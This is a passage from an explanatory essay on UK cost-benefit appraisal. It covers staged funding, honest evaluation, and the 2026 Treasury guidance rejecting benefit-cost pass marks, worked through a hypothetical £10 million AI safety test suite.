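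A range can also be too narrow, since the people who choose the central estimate usually choose the range's limits. HM Treasury made this easier to detect by promising, in its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), to publish the business cases for major projects. By June 2026 it reported that departments were doing so consistently. A £10 million test suite would probably be too small to count as a major project, so its business case would be public only if the funder chose to publish it.

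Evaluation works best if officials plan it before they spend the money. They need to record what happens without the tool, because nobody can measure it later. For a test suite, they could write down how many labs should be using it after a year, what share of planted faults it should catch, and how many release decisions it should change. Promoters could not then pick whichever figure looked good. Each finished evaluation would also add a case to the missing reference class.

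The results arrive after the decision, but officials can get round this by paying in stages. Suppose a suite costs £10 million and has an even chance of being worth £24 million, if the labs join, or £4 million, if they do not. Committing the whole sum up front has an expected net value of £4 million. If a £2 million first stage shows whether the labs will join, officials can spend the other £8 million only if they do, and the expected net value rises to £6 million. This gain is lost if officials are unwilling to stop when the labs do not join.

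Even a well-planned evaluation cannot show that a test suite prevented a catastrophe, but it can show that the suite failed at an earlier step, for example if no lab changed anything after a failed test.

### Should there be a pass mark?

Many British officials used to treat a particular benefit-cost ratio, often 1 or 2, as the minimum for funding. Contributors told the Treasury's 2025 review that this turned the ratio into a target. Promoters concentrated on benefits they could price, which put projects with hard-to-price benefits at a disadvantage. The UK government's 2026 guidance therefore rejects such thresholds but still requires "rigorous scrutiny" of proposals with low ratios. It also rules out using ratios to compare projects with different objectives.

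A threshold benefit-cost ratio of 2 would reward promoters for inflating their figures. The hypothetical suite would fail at its honest ratio of 1.2 but pass at the inflated 4.0, even after a 50 per cent correction. By Eliasson and Fosgerau's argument, raising the threshold would also increase the average disappointment, even if every promoter were honest.

Supporters mostly defend the change as fairer to poorer regions. A former Treasury official, in Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, expects it to help good projects outside London and the South East and also welcomes the extra scrutiny of low ratios. The Institution of Civil Engineers argues that ratios often miss social benefits and resilience and can disadvantage lower-income areas. The Treasury's review found no conclusive evidence that its method was biased against any region, but admitted that it could not easily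 prove the method was unbiased while so many business cases were secret.

The opposing worry is that ministers will find it easier to fund projects they favour. The 2025 review says openly that ministers take political considerations into account. According to an article in Prospect magazine, politicians and lobbyists often blame the Treasury's guidance when it blocks funding they want. A fixed threshold at least gave officials a simple reason to refuse, and ministers can more easily influence "a balanced judgement".

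Neither side has results to cite yet, because the new guidance dates only from February 2026. The Treasury says the guidance will shape the decision on Northern Powerhouse Rail, a set of planned rail improvements in the north of England. That decision could be an early test.

For AI safety, the case against a threshold seems stronger because much of the benefit has no agreed price. Flyvbjerg and Bester, who criticize the forecasts, also want cost-benefit analysis to be one input among many in a democratic decision. But a promoter can inflate an unpriced benefit even more easily than a priced one, because there is no figure to check. Officials can limit this by publishing the switching value for the unpriced benefits, and a minister who approves the project should have to explain publicly why those benefits are worth that much.
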